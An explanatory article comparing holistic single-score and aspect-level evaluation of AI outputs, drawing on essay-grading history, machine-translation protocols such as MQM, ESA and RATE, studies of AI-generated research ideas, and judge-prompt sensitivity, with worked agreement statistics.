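# Aspect-Level and Single-Score Evaluation of AI Outputs: What Each Reveals, What It Costs, and Whether Profiles Can Rank Systems

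## What are single-score and aspect-level evaluation, and where do they come from?

In single-score evaluation, a rater, either a person or a language model, reads an AI system's output and gives it one overall mark. In aspect-level evaluation, the rater marks several named aspects separately, such as correctness, clarity and novelty, producing a profile of scores. Teachers and examiners faced the same choice with student essays decades before there were AI outputs to grade, and they call the two methods holistic and analytic scoring. Either method can come with a rubric, a set of written instructions for what to judge and what each score level means.

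### One answer, five scores

Suppose someone asks an assistant to explain in two sentences why the sky is blue and sunsets are red, and gets this reply: "Air scatters blue light much more than red light, so blue reaches our eyes from all over the sky. At sunset the light crosses less air, which leaves mostly red." The reply reads well but contains one bad mistake, since light from a low sun crosses more air and loses its blue on the way. Here is how a rater might score it in the five common formats.

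| Format | What the rater records | Qualities judged | Unit judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall rating | 3 out of 5 | One | Whole answer |
| Choice between two answers | Prefers a clumsier rival that gets the sunset right | One | Whole answer |
| Rating per aspect | Correctness 2, clarity 5, completeness 4 | Three | Whole answer |
| Checklist | Two sentences long: yes. Blue scatters more: yes. Sunset light crosses more air: no | One per item | Whole answer |
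| Error spans | "less air", a major error | One, or several if each error gets a category | A few words |

The rater reached the 3 by weighing the answer's qualities without recording how, and a stricter rater could defend a 2. Choosing between two answers requires no scale, but the result depends on the other answer. This one would beat a reply with two mistakes. The checklist works only for this prompt, since an item about sunsets is useless for grading an answer about tax law. The error span marks exactly where the fault is but doesn't show what the rest of the answer does well.

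The last two columns of the table can vary independently. One is the number of qualities the rater judges, and the other is the size of the text being judged. A rater can give one overall mark to every sentence, or six aspect marks to a whole essay. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, uses a similar grid. It sorts rubrics into holistic, analytic and "atomic" (made up of yes/no items), and also by whether the rater judges the final response or the reasoning steps that led to it. In the table's terms, a single verdict on each reasoning step covers one quality of a small unit of text.

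Studies often change both the unit being judged and the number of qualities judged. A researcher who replaces an overall rating of each sentence with marking and classifying individual errors makes both changes, and cannot tell which one produced a better result. An early translation experiment in *(Meta-) Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Callison-Burch, Fordyce and colleagues, 2007) changed only the unit. Annotators compared rival translations of whole sentences and, separately, of short phrases taken from them, choosing better, worse or equal in both tasks. They agreed on 58 percent of the sentence comparisons and 69 percent of the phrase comparisons, not counting phrases that the systems had translated identically. Neither task split quality into aspects, so a smaller unit can by itself make raters agree more.

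### How to measure agreement

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between outputs and not rater noise:

reliability = variance from outputs / (variance from outputs + variance from noise)

Averaging several raters' scores reduces the noise. If the scores of any two raters correlate at *r*, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the average of *k* such raters a reliability of *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). When *r* is .31, one rater's score is mostly noise, but the average of four raters' scores has a reliability of .64. By definition, reliability also depends on the outputs. The same raters are less reliable on a batch of nearly equal answers, because the answers differ less in quality and the numerator of the fraction is therefore smaller.

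Percent agreement is simpler: the proportion of outputs to which two raters give the same score. Its weakness is that raters who guess will also agree some of the time. Kappa corrects for this. If *P(A)* is the observed agreement and *P(E)* the agreement to expect by chance, then

kappa = (*P(A)* − *P(E)*) / (1 − *P(E)*)

so that 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Take two raters who sort 100 answers into acceptable and unacceptable. Both accept 40 and both reject 30. The first alone accepts another 10, the second alone another 20. They agree on 70 answers, so *P(A)* is .70. The first rater accepts 50 percent of the answers and the second 60 percent, and two people guessing at those rates would agree with probability .5 × .6 + .5 × .4 = .50. Kappa is (.70 − .50) / (1 − .50) = .40.

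Now the same raters judge 100 answers from a much better system. Both accept 90, each alone accepts 5 more, and they never reject the same answer. Agreement has risen to 90 percent. But each rater now accepts 95 percent of the answers, so chance agreement is .95 × .95 + .05 × .05 = .905, and kappa is about −.05, slightly worse than guessing. This correctly reflects the raters' failure to agree on any rejection, but it is a poor guide to how they would do on a mixed batch, which would include bad answers for them to agree about. We should therefore expect low kappas wherever nearly every output gets the same score.

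Kappa also depends heavily on how the researcher sets *P(E)*, the chance term, so a kappa reported without that term is hard to interpret. Callison-Burch and colleagues set it at one divided by the number of options, or .50 for two options, which gives the second batch a kappa of (.90 − .50) / .50 = .80.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It can handle more than two raters and missing scores. It can also treat a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5, which plain kappa cannot. Error spans need a further adaptation because raters decide for themselves where each span starts and stops, so there is no fixed list of items to agree on. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses a "unitized" alpha alongside a direct measure of matching spans. The usual measure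 of matching is F1, a number from 0 to 1 that combines the share of rater A's marks that rater B also made with the share of B's marks that A also made. F1 tends to be low. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports an F1 of at most .51 between two rounds of human marking on translations from a 2023 test set.

Often only the order matters. Spearman's rank correlation compares two rankings of *n* systems through the difference *d* between each system's two ranks:

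rho = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

If one method ranks four systems A, B, C, D and another ranks them B, A, C, D, the ranks of two systems differ by 1, the other two match, and rho is 1 − 12/60 = .80. A high correlation does not guarantee agreement, since a rater who always gives one point less than a colleague has a rank correlation of 1 with that colleague and a percent agreement of 0.

### Essay grading

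The long record in education does not settle which method is better. *Holistic Scoring of Written Discourse To 1985*, an annotated history (Haswell and Elliot, 2019), defines holistic scoring as giving the whole essay a single mark based on at least two independent ratings. Around 1934, the British researchers Philip Hartog and Edmond Rhodes had ten teachers score 75 school essays by general impression, then 75 comparable essays on a weighted analytic scale, with separate marks for ideas, vocabulary, grammar and punctuation, sentence structure, spelling and handwriting. The impression marks were more spread out, and the analytic marks were more lenient. A few years later, B. M. D. Cast, a psychology student in London, compared twelve teachers' marking of forty compositions and found that analytic marking was best at telling candidates apart, with general impression almost as good.

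In 1940, the county of Devon used impression marking, in which a reader gives each essay a single overall mark. Four teachers each read about 2,500 entrance-examination essays quickly, and the examiners averaged their marks. Stephen Wiseman, who later ran the scheme, judged it better than analytic marking. In his experience, the obviously best essay often did not get the highest total when he marked its parts separately and added up the marks. He still thought analytic marks were better for teaching.

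In the United States, the starting point was disagreement among readers. For *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (1961), Diederich, French and Carlton asked 53 readers from six fields, among them English teachers, lawyers and business executives, to grade 300 student papers on a nine-point scale without guidance. The median correlation between readers was .31, and 94 percent of the papers received at least seven of the nine possible grades. The researchers traced the disagreement to five "schools of thought", named after ideas, form, flavor, mechanics and wording. Diederich later built a popular analytic scale from them. Haswell and Elliot argue that the same data favor a single score, because the limited agreement among readers reflected one general factor, which a single score naturally records.

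Cost was a major reason for the shift towards single scores. *Reliability of Reading of the College Board English Composition Test, December 1963* (1964) reports that about 80,000 candidates wrote a 20-minute essay in December 1963 for the College Board, the American admissions-testing body, and that 145 readers marked the essays within a week. Each reported score was the sum of two readings, so each reader did about 1,100 readings on average, which left no time to give every essay six separate marks. In Britain, James Britton and colleagues showed in 1966 that pooling three quick impression marks gave a reliability of .77 and beat two examination-board markers working analytically, at minimal cost. Some of that advantage may come from the third reader.

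Starting in 1973, the National Assessment of Educational Progress, the federal survey of American schools, tried scoring essays on features essential to the particular task, because educators wanted more information than an overall score gave them. Its report on the decade to 1984 used both kinds of score.

### Machine translation

Researchers in machine translation went through a similar cycle faster and with better records, thanks to WMT, a yearly workshop (now a conference) that compares translation systems on shared test sets. In 2006 and 2007, its official human evaluation scored two aspects on five-point scales. Adequacy ran from "all" of the reference translation's meaning to "none", and fluency from flawless to incomprehensible. Callison-Burch and colleagues found three problems. The two scores correlated so highly that the researchers doubted whether people could separate the aspects.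 Annotators had no guidance on how to tell one level from the next. They also agreed poorly with one another, with a kappa of .23 for adequacy and .25 for fluency, against .37 when they ranked sentences from best to worst. The scale accounted for part of that gap, since the kappas rose to .31 and .28 when the researchers kept only the order implied by the adequacy and fluency scores.

WMT made ranking its official evaluation method in 2008. But a ranking doesn't show how far apart the translations are in quality, or whether the winner is excellent or just the least bad. In 2017 WMT replaced ranking with Direct Assessment, in which the rater gives each translation a single score from 0 to 100. Since 2022 the scale has included fuller descriptions of its levels.

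Multidimensional Quality Metrics, or MQM, is far more demanding. The rater, normally a trained professional, marks every error in the translation, assigns each one a category such as terminology or style, and grades it minor or major. WMT adopted it in 2021 as the standard against which to test automatic metrics. A simple formula then turns the marks into a score:

score = −5 × (major errors) − 1 × (minor errors)

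In *Error Span Annotation*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) point out that this total grows with the length of the text. A passage with two major errors scores −10. Repeating the passage and its translation changes the score to −20, though the translation is no worse.

Error Span Annotation (ESA) keeps MQM's error marking but drops its categories. The rater highlights each problem as minor (such as grammar or style) or major (a changed meaning), marks omissions with a special tag, and then, with all the marks in view, gives the segment an overall score from 0 to 100. In one example, a system translated "I've entered the burrata dimension" into German with the verb for entering data. The mistake affected two separate words, so the annotator marked two spans. The MQM formula would have counted it twice, but the annotator recognized it as one mistake and gave the sentence 70.

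On the two axes, ESA has a small unit and hardly any separate qualities, and it produces a single score. Along with MQM, it has become the working standard. WMT (2026) planned a contrastive version for its 2026 round, in which raters see several systems' translations side by side. *Pearmut* (Zouhar and Kocmi, 2026) describes another variant, in which software marks the likely errors first and the rater corrects the marks. Separate aspect scores have also returned. RATE, a 2025 protocol that *Beyond Prompts* (2026) applies to English–Russian translation, adds scores for accuracy and fluency to the error spans, much like the separate scores WMT used in 2006.

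### Language models

Evaluation of general-purpose language models began mostly with overall judgements. In their survey, Chen and colleagues say that until 2023 researchers treated quality as a single thing and recorded it as a preference or a number. Their standard example is MT-Bench, a 2023 test of chat assistants in which a judge model grades whole answers. They class G-Eval, where a judge model scores a text aspect by aspect, as an analytic method, and HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 test of medical conversations, as an atomic one, because its graders work through lists of specific criteria. The survey presents this as an evolution from overall scores to rubrics, which fits the dates only loosely because MT-Bench and G-Eval both appeared in 2023. It is safer to say that research has shifted towards rubrics, partly because developers now use the same criteria to train models as well as to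 grade them.

### The case for each

A single score is cheaper to collect than a set of aspect scores. The rater makes only one decision per output, which is why large testing programmes prefer it, as Park explains in *Scoring Procedures for Assessing Writing*. In translation, Kocmi and colleagues estimate that a segment scored with MQM can cost up to ten times as much as one given a plain overall rating. Low cost matters in a field where many researchers skip human raters altogether. Zouhar and Kocmi found no human evaluation in 55 of 82 recent papers on translation models. The better argument for a single score is that it lets the rater decide what matters in each case. A wrong dose should fail a medical answer however well it reads, while a wrong date in a bedtime story hardly matters, and no fixed set of weights handles both. Wiseman made the same point in complaining that the best essay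 had failed to come top. An overall score may also be all that someone needs to pick the better of two systems.

A profile shows the strengths and weaknesses behind a score. Park's example is second-language writers, some of whom have good ideas and weak grammar and others the reverse, so two very different essays can earn the same mark. Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam (2022), in *Repairing the Cracked Foundation*, a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, distinguish selecting the best model from finding out how good it is, and argue that no single number can do the second. Readers of a profile can also weight the aspects themselves. The sky answer scored 2 for correctness, 5 for clarity and 4 for completeness. A science teacher who weights the three at 70, 20 and 10 percent gets 2.8. An editor who has a fact-checker, and so prefers weights of 20, 60 and 20 percent, gets 4.2. Neither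 could have worked out their result from the rater's overall 3. Both need the three scores to be separate judgements, free of halo, which is the influence of a rater's general impression on every aspect score.

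## What does a profile reveal that a single score hides?

A profile might show a developer what to fix, help a user pick the system that suits a particular job, and expose the weights hidden in an overall score. Each benefit needs its own evidence. For example, a profile can guide repairs to a system even when there is no other system to compare it with, but it can change a user's choice only if one system is better on some aspects and another is better on others.

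### Accuracy and fluency in English–Russian translation

*Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (Popov, Negodin and colleagues, 2026) presents RATE, the protocol that adds accuracy and fluency scores to error spans. The team hired 13 professional translators to annotate English–Russian translations from WMT's 2024 round, seven sets by machine systems and one by a human translator. Each set covered the same 497 segments of news, fiction, social media posts and speech, giving 3,976 translated segments. For each one, the rater highlighted the errors, gave each error a category and a severity from 1 to 5, and then scored the translation from 0 to 100 for accuracy and separately for fluency. Most of the researchers work at Yandex, whose own system was one of the seven.

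| System | Accuracy | Fluency | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 80.8 | 87.1 | 83.9 |
| Dubformer | 83.7 | 84.1 | 83.9 |
| Claude 3.5 | 82.4 | 78.8 | 80.6 |
| Unbabel | 76.1 | 81.1 | 78.6 |
| Yandex | 73.9 | 82.8 | 78.3 |
| GPT-4 | 78.1 | 74.8 | 76.5 |
| Online-G | 71.5 | 77.3 | 74.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 71.4 | 69.0 | 70.2 |

The average scores of the human translation and Dubformer's differ by only 0.07 points, but the profile shows Dubformer leading by 2.8 points on accuracy and trailing by 3.0 on fluency. Claude 3.5 also beats the human translation on accuracy and trails it by more than 8 points on fluency. Popov and colleagues conclude that the best systems may have overtaken human translators in accuracy while still lagging in fluency. That conclusion has to be tentative because the comparison uses a single human reference translation in one language pair, and Claude's lead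 on accuracy is only 1.6 points.

Developers can use separate accuracy and fluency scores to decide what to improve. Claude 3.5 and Yandex's system are 2.3 points apart on average, but Claude's weakness is its Russian prose, while Yandex's is conveying meaning. This works only if the two scores respond to different faults, and they did. Kendall's tau, another rank correlation, was −.65 between a segment's accuracy score and its number of meaning errors, but −.21 between accuracy and errors of form, such as bad grammar or awkward phrasing. For fluency, it was −.27 with meaning errors and −.61 with errors of form. The same people marked the errors and gave the scores, so part of this match may only mean that they were consistent.

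The aspect scores help narrow down what is wrong with the translations, but the marked errors are needed to identify the specific problems. Across all eight sets of translations, the raters found nearly two fluency errors per segment, with an average severity of 2.8, and 1.2 mistranslations, with an average severity of 4.0. Inconsistency, such as translating one term in two ways within a text, was the most severe category, averaging 4.5, but it appeared in only about one segment in fourteen. A developer could learn all of this from categorized error spans without either 100-point score.

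### Better raters or a better protocol?

RATE also separated the systems far more sharply than WMT's own campaign had done. The usual way to express this is in clusters, meaning groups of systems whose scores do not differ significantly from one another. More clusters mean a finer ranking. Popov and colleagues compared three sets of annotations of the same segments:

| | WMT raters, ESA | In-house raters, ESA | Specialists, RATE |
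|---|---|---|---|
| Median time per segment | 34 seconds | 2.5 minutes | 6.3 minutes |
| Errors per segment | 0.65 | 3.34 | 4.66 |
| Major errors per segment | 0.22 | 1.68 | 1.74 |
| Clusters, by 0–100 score | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| Clusters, by MQM formula | 4 | 5 | 8 |

The middle column is evidence against crediting the new protocol for the difference between the first and last columns. Its raters were native Russian speakers with advanced English, and they used ESA, the same protocol as the WMT campaign, with some added examples in the guidelines. They took about four times as long on each segment as the WMT raters and found about five times as many errors. Their 0–100 scores separated the eight systems into six clusters, even though they did not score accuracy and fluency separately. The WMT scores had produced two clusters, one of which held seven of the systems.

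Moving from the middle column to the last adds one cluster by the 0–100 score, three clusters by the MQM formula, and 1.3 errors per segment, almost none of them major. Even this smaller gain has several possible causes. The specialists were professional translators who earned twice the hourly wage and took more than twice as long. Popov and colleagues acknowledge that a fair comparison would have the same raters use every protocol, but say they could not afford one.

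Another reason not to credit the profile with the finer ranking is that all of these clusters come from single scores. RATE gets seven clusters by averaging accuracy and fluency into one number, and eight by putting its marked errors through the MQM formula. The finer ranking is therefore evidence for using careful raters and giving them enough time. The evidence for the profile is narrower. With the same specialists and the same segments, the average put Dubformer level with the human translator, and the separate accuracy and fluency scores showed how the two differed.

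### Which system suits which user?

Claude 3.5 scores 8.5 points higher than Yandex's system on accuracy but 4.0 points lower on fluency. Claude therefore ranks higher for users who give accuracy more than about 32 percent of the weight, and Yandex's system ranks higher for users who give it less. A law firm could reasonably choose Claude, while a publisher of light fiction could reasonably choose Yandex's system.

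But this benefit can easily disappear. In the same table, Dubformer beats all six other machine systems on both aspects, so a user choosing among the seven should take it whatever the weights, unless something outside the table, such as price, rules it out. The profile changes a decision only between Dubformer and the human translator, where the better choice changes at an accuracy weight of 51 percent, or among the systems below them.

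Flamich, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score*, give a theoretical reason to expect such conflicts at high levels of quality. In their example, no English translation of the German sentence "Meine Lehrerin ist nett" is both perfectly accurate and perfectly natural. "My teacher is nice" is natural but drops the fact that the teacher is a woman, while "My female teacher is nice" keeps that fact but sounds odd.

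A system's accuracy is how close its translations come, on average, to the meaning of the source or of a reference translation, by whatever metric the evaluator chooses. Its naturalness is how closely the distribution of all its outputs matches the distribution of texts that people originally wrote in the target language. A system that ignored its input and printed random native sentences could therefore be perfectly natural but useless. Let *A*(*N*) be the highest accuracy that any system can reach while keeping its naturalness at *N* or above. Raising *N* can only rule systems out, so *A*(*N*) can never go up as *N* rises.

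That alone allows a flat curve, with no conflict between accuracy and naturalness. To rule this out, Flamich and colleagues argue that what counts as natural English shouldn't depend on which language a text came from. The outputs of the most accurate possible system do depend on the source language, so they would match native English only by coincidence. Barring such a coincidence, the curve must fall somewhere. For a large class of distance measures, they also prove that the curve is concave, so accuracy falls faster as naturalness increases. The proof doesn't show how steep the fall is, but they expect a mild conflict between close relatives such as Spanish and Catalan, and a severe one between languages as distant as German and Japanese.

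They also looked for the conflict in WMT's 2024 results, using accuracy and fluency scores that they derived from human MQM annotations. The two scores rose together among weaker systems, but among the best systems higher accuracy went with lower fluency, most clearly in English–German and Japanese–Chinese. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the systems at the frontier are by definition those that no other system beats on both aspects, and any such group has to trade one aspect for the other. Still, a single score loses little when systems are poor, since the better system is usually better on both aspects, whereas with good systems it can hide the difference that a user has to decide on.

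Flamich and colleagues use the same data to explain why Unbabel's 2024 system dominated the automatic rankings while human raters preferred other systems. Unbabel had tuned its system to Comet, an automatic metric that compares a translation with its source and a reference. In the human annotations, the system scored well on accuracy and worse on fluency, which is what over-tuning to such a metric would produce. This explanation doesn't obviously carry over to other languages. The English–Russian scores above show no such imbalance, with Unbabel's system fifth of eight on accuracy and fourth on fluency.

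### Research ideas before and after the work

Translation quality has only a few obvious aspects, but experts disagree about what makes a research idea good. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) had 49 researchers write one idea each about language models, generated another 49 with a model, and recruited 79 researchers to review the ideas without knowing their source. On ten-point scales, the model's ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty, and the human ideas averaged 4.84. The model's ideas also scored higher on excitement (5.19 to 4.55) and expected effectiveness (5.47 to 5.13), but slightly lower on feasibility (6.34 to 6.61). Only the difference in novelty was significant in all of the study's statistical tests.

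The overall scores were 4.85 and 4.68, a gap that chance could easily produce. Anyone who saw only those two numbers would conclude that the model's ideas were about as good as the experts' and miss the one clear difference between them.

The follow-up tested whether the ideas were any good in practice. For Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, 43 researchers each carried out one randomly assigned idea, spending 103 hours on average and writing a short paper about the results. Another 58 experts then reviewed the papers, again without knowing where the ideas had come from. The scores for these 43 ideas changed as follows:

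| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell on every measure, and by significantly more than the human ideas' scores. The human ideas then led on all four measures, although with only 43 projects that lead could be due to chance. The AI ideas' scores dropped by 1.88 points for effectiveness, 1.76 for excitement and 1.05 for novelty, so reviewers had overestimated how well the ideas would work by more than they had overestimated their originality. This makes sense because reviewers had to predict effectiveness in the first round but could judge it from actual results in the second. The overall score fell by 1.98, which doesn't show why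 the ideas were rated lower.

For the human ideas, by contrast, the overall score fell by 0.63 while the scores for novelty, excitement and effectiveness barely moved. The single score therefore reflected a problem that the three aspects rated in both reviews did not cover. The written comments suggest an explanation, since reviewers wrote far more about experimental design, missing comparisons and the rigor of the evidence once they had real experiments to assess. The second review form included soundness, but the first did not, so nobody could measure how it changed.

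The reviewers also did not score feasibility again, but the researchers who carried out the ideas ran into some problems. To save time and money, they replaced the human evaluations in six of the 24 AI ideas with automatic ones, and none of the 19 human ideas needed that change. Leaving out those six ideas hardly alters the results.

The first-round scores predicted little about the scores after execution, which is the more worrying finding for someone deciding which ideas to fund. Si and colleagues correlated each idea's scores before and after execution. For the AI ideas, the correlations ranged from −.32 for excitement to .17 for effectiveness, and for the human ideas, from −.08 for novelty to .21 for excitement. With about twenty ideas in each group, none of these is clearly different from zero. The overall scores did no better, at −.09 for the AI ideas and .16 for the human ideas. In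 this study, the profile gave more detail than the single score but was no more useful for picking the best ideas.

### The weights inside an overall score

When raters give both aspect scores and an overall score, we can estimate how they combined the aspect scores. In the 2024 idea reviews, the overall score correlated .85 with excitement, .73 with novelty, .64 with effectiveness and only .10 with feasibility. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* takes this as a sign that reviewers cared most about novelty and excitement.

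The raw correlations exaggerate novelty's role, however, because exciting ideas also tended to be novel. A linear regression separates the two. It estimates how far the overall score moves, in standard deviations, when one aspect rises by one standard deviation and the others stay put. Both studies published enough correlations to calculate these weights:

| Aspect | Correlation with overall, ideas | Weight, ideas | Correlation with overall, finished papers | Weight, finished papers |
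|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excitement | .85 | .54 | .77 | .43 |
| Novelty | .73 | .26 | .62 | .12 |
| Effectiveness | .64 | .22 | .65 | .30 |
| Feasibility | .10 | .08 | not scored | not scored |
| Soundness | not scored | not scored | .64 | .27 |

Together the four aspects account for about 80 percent of the variation in the overall score for ideas, and 77 percent for papers. Novelty's weight is about half as large in the second round, though the two columns of weights are not strictly comparable because soundness replaced feasibility. A funder who picked ideas by overall score would have selected mostly for excitement and almost ignored feasibility, which few funders would do deliberately.

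Excitement has a large weight partly because of how the form defines its scores. In the 2025 version, a 6 for excitement meant the paper was exciting enough for a major AI conference, and a 6 overall meant it was just above the bar for acceptance. These definitions overlap so much that excitement is partly a second overall score.

Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, raise the more basic problem that linear regression assumes raters add up weighted scores, when many do not. A reviewer might reject any unsound paper, so that extra novelty counts for a lot, but only above some level of soundness. They prove that, for some rules of this general type, a linear fit can reverse the aspects' order of importance when the data are unevenly spread. Their alternative assumes only that raising an aspect score never lowers the overall score, and it stays close to a linear formula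 except where the data don't support one.

They applied this method to reviews from the 2026 round of ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, where reviewers score contribution, soundness and presentation as well as giving an overall rating. Contribution was by far the best predictor of the rating. They then compared each rating with the typical rating that reviewers as a group gave for the same three aspect scores. In a simplified model of selection, removing individual reviewers' deviations from that typical rating would change nearly 16 percent of accept-or-reject decisions.

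This is the strongest evidence that hidden weights have consequences, since it suggests that a paper's outcome depends partly on how its particular reviewers weight the aspects. Kitch and Shah treat the deviations as a bias to remove. Some surely are, but a reviewer who spots a fatal flaw outside the three aspects has a good reason to deviate, as the reviewers of the human ideas apparently had when they lowered only the overall score.

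In translation, the rating instructions set some of the weighting. ESA's guidelines describe the levels of its 0–100 scale by how much of the meaning survives, so they direct raters to put accuracy first. The in-house ESA raters ranked Dubformer first, Claude 3.5 second and the human translation third, the same order as the specialists' accuracy scores. Averaging accuracy and fluency equally puts the human translation first. Popov and colleagues consider claims that machines have surpassed human translators too simple, partly because of this bias towards accuracy.

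A judge model's overall score can also be checked against its aspect scores. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation (2026)* calls the fit between them "schematic adherence". The method predicts a judge's overall verdicts from its aspect scores, allowing for interactions between aspects, and computes *R*², the share of variation explained. The square root of the unexplained share, √(1 − *R*²), measures inconsistency, so a judge with an *R*² of .75 would score .50. If inconsistency is high, the aspect scores reported with a verdict explain it poorly.

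### Changing the judge's instructions

If an overall score contains hidden weights, changing the weights should change the score. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, tested this on Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a judge model compares a system's answers with those of a baseline model. Yorke kept the same 500 prompts and the same answers from GPT-4.1 mini and the baseline, o3-mini, and varied only the instructions to the judge, GPT-4.1. The eight versions of the instructions combined two sets of criteria, two output formats and two task descriptions. The judge saw each pair of answers in both orders, and its verdicts became a score from 0 to 100, where 50 means the two systems are level.

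Across the eight versions, the score ranged from 49.36 to 53.87. One change bears directly on weights. Yorke replaced Arena-Hard's standard instructions, which list qualities such as helpfulness, relevance, concision and creativity, with criteria that put correctness above helpfulness. The score fell by 0.49, which is indistinguishable from no change, but the outcome (a win for either system, or a tie) changed on 26.9 percent of prompts.

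Most of that was noise, since 21.2 percent of outcomes changed when Yorke simply reran the standard instructions. Allowing for the noise in both versions, the new criteria changed outcomes on an extra 6.7 percent of prompts. The changes favoring each system nearly cancelled out, so the overall score didn't show that the judge was now weighing the answers differently.

The largest shift came from a prompt that asked for a verdict with no reasoning and also dropped several other instructions. The score fell by 4.09 points, from just above 53 to just below 50, so the nominal winner switched from GPT-4.1 mini to o3-mini. Few verdicts reversed, and the judge mostly called more ties, on 43.5 percent of prompts instead of 18.5 percent.

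Noise alone can reorder systems on a crowded leaderboard. In three identical runs of the standard instructions, GPT-4.1 mini ranked 11th, 7th and 11th out of 28 when compared with Arena-Hard's published results for 27 other models. Yorke did not work out its rank under the other instructions, which would require judging all the other models again because their scores would change too.

Yorke chose two systems that were nearly level, so these rates are probably higher than they would be for an uneven match. The study also had almost no correct answers to check against, so it can't show which instructions are better. On one programming prompt, GPT-4.1 mini's program failed all three of the prompt's worked examples and o3-mini's passed them all, but in one run the standard judge gave GPT-4.1 mini a decisive win. The judge with accuracy-first criteria preferred o3-mini's program. The standard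 judge did too when Yorke ran it again three months later, so its first verdict may have been due to chance rather than the criteria.

Yorke collected no aspect scores, so the study can't show that a profile would have been steadier, and there is some reason to doubt it. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten reasoning models rate sentences for sentiment and toxicity, each a single named quality. Changing the rating scale alone shifted the measured bias by up to 0.93 points. Naming the aspect makes clear what the judge should measure, but the judge's scores can still depend on how the question is asked.

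### Does anyone decide better with a profile?

A profile explains a result only if its aspects are the right ones for the reader. RATE has no category for terminology because Popov and colleagues found the boundary of a "term" too vague for annotators to apply consistently. Wrong terms mostly count as mistranslations instead. That is sensible for ranking systems, but a medical device maker that needs every part to keep its approved name would lose the figure it most wants. Aspects must also differ in practice, but judge models in particular often give closely related scores for supposedly separate qualities, as *Style Outweighs Substance (2024)* found with GPT-4o.

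Someone also has to act on the profile, and there is little evidence that people do so successfully. Chen and colleagues argue that explicit criteria make evaluation "actionable", and Popov and colleagues use the same word for RATE's error categories. Neither work follows a developer who used the results to improve a system or a user who used them to choose one. The closest evidence in the survey by Chen and colleagues is from training, where checklist items gave a better training signal than a model that produces a single reward. A training algorithm can evidently use the extra detail, but people may find a long list of scores hard to read or look only at the average.

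A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could give two groups of developers the same system and the same sample of its outputs, adding overall scores for one group and profiles for the other. They could then compare the systems the groups produce a month later. They could also have users choose systems using either scores or profiles, and compare how satisfied the users are with their choices. The studies of translation and research ideas establish that profiles contain information that an overall score loses, but they measured what raters wrote down, not how anyone used it.

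## Do raters agree more on aspects than on an overall score?

Agreement depends on the aspect. Human raters tend to agree about things they can check against a fact or find on the page, such as whether an answer names a particular drug. They agree much less about relevance, coherence or novelty. Few studies have had the same people score the same outputs both by aspect and overall, so most of the evidence is indirect.

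### Rating clinical answers whole or by the sentence

In *CQA-EVAL*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected three answers to each of 100 questions that patients had sent to a health app: one from physicians, one from GPT-4 and one from Llama 3.1. Six other physicians, in two groups of three, rated the 300 answers for correctness, relevance and whether they communicated risks. In one design they rated each answer as a whole, and in the other they rated up to six sentences per answer, one at a time, with the sentence highlighted in the full answer. The physicians alternated between blocks of the two designs and had detailed written guidelines for both.

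The researchers collapsed the five-point ratings to three levels (agree, neutral, disagree) before measuring agreement. They also combined the sentence ratings into a yes or no for each answer. An answer failed on correctness if any sentence was incorrect, and it passed on relevance or risks if at least one sentence was good.

| Aspect | Whole answer | Single sentences | Sentences combined into yes or no |
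|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | .74 | .90 | .88 |
| Relevance | .71 | .32 | .29 |
| Communicates risks | .24 | .43 | .27 |

These figures are Randolph's kappa, which sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of options. With three options, a kappa of .74 means pairs of physicians gave the same rating 83 percent of the time, and .90 means 93 percent. For relevance, they agreed 81 percent of the time when rating whole answers and 55 percent when rating sentences.

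Raters judge the same three aspects in both designs, so the experiment compares large units with small ones and can't show whether splitting an overall score into aspects makes raters agree more. It does show that no single unit is best for every aspect.

Bologna and colleagues suggest that the difference depends on what a rater has to consider. Suppose a patient asks whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood pressure tablets. A physician can check the sentence "Ibuprofen can raise blood pressure" without reading the rest of the answer. "High blood pressure often has no symptoms" is just as easy to check, but its relevance depends on the sentences around it. If the answer fails to mention possible kidney damage, a rater has to notice the omission by thinking of the warnings a good answer would include, and two physicians may think of different ones. In line with this explanation, the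 physicians felt that rating individual sentences made them more accurate, but found it harder when context mattered.

The size of the gain for correctness is less certain, because the physicians found so few errors. In the sentence design, the average correctness scores out of 1 were 0.98 for GPT-4, 0.93 for Llama and 0.99 for the physicians' answers. Two raters who each passed a random 97 percent of answers without reading them would agree on 94 percent, which gives a Randolph's kappa of .88, matching the table. The physicians were presumably not guessing, but this statistic can't rule it out. When whole answers were rated, the physicians' answers averaged only 0.78 for correctness, which left more room for disagreement. Relevance scores were instead higher for whole answers, at 0.70 to 0.94, than for sentences, at 0.64 to 0.79. Part of the change in agreement on both aspects may come from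 how much the ratings varied.

### Time, sampling and the physicians' scores

The physicians took 239 seconds on average to rate a whole answer and 460 to rate its sentences. They were about equally confident in both designs. They found the sentence ratings more demanding but less frustrating.

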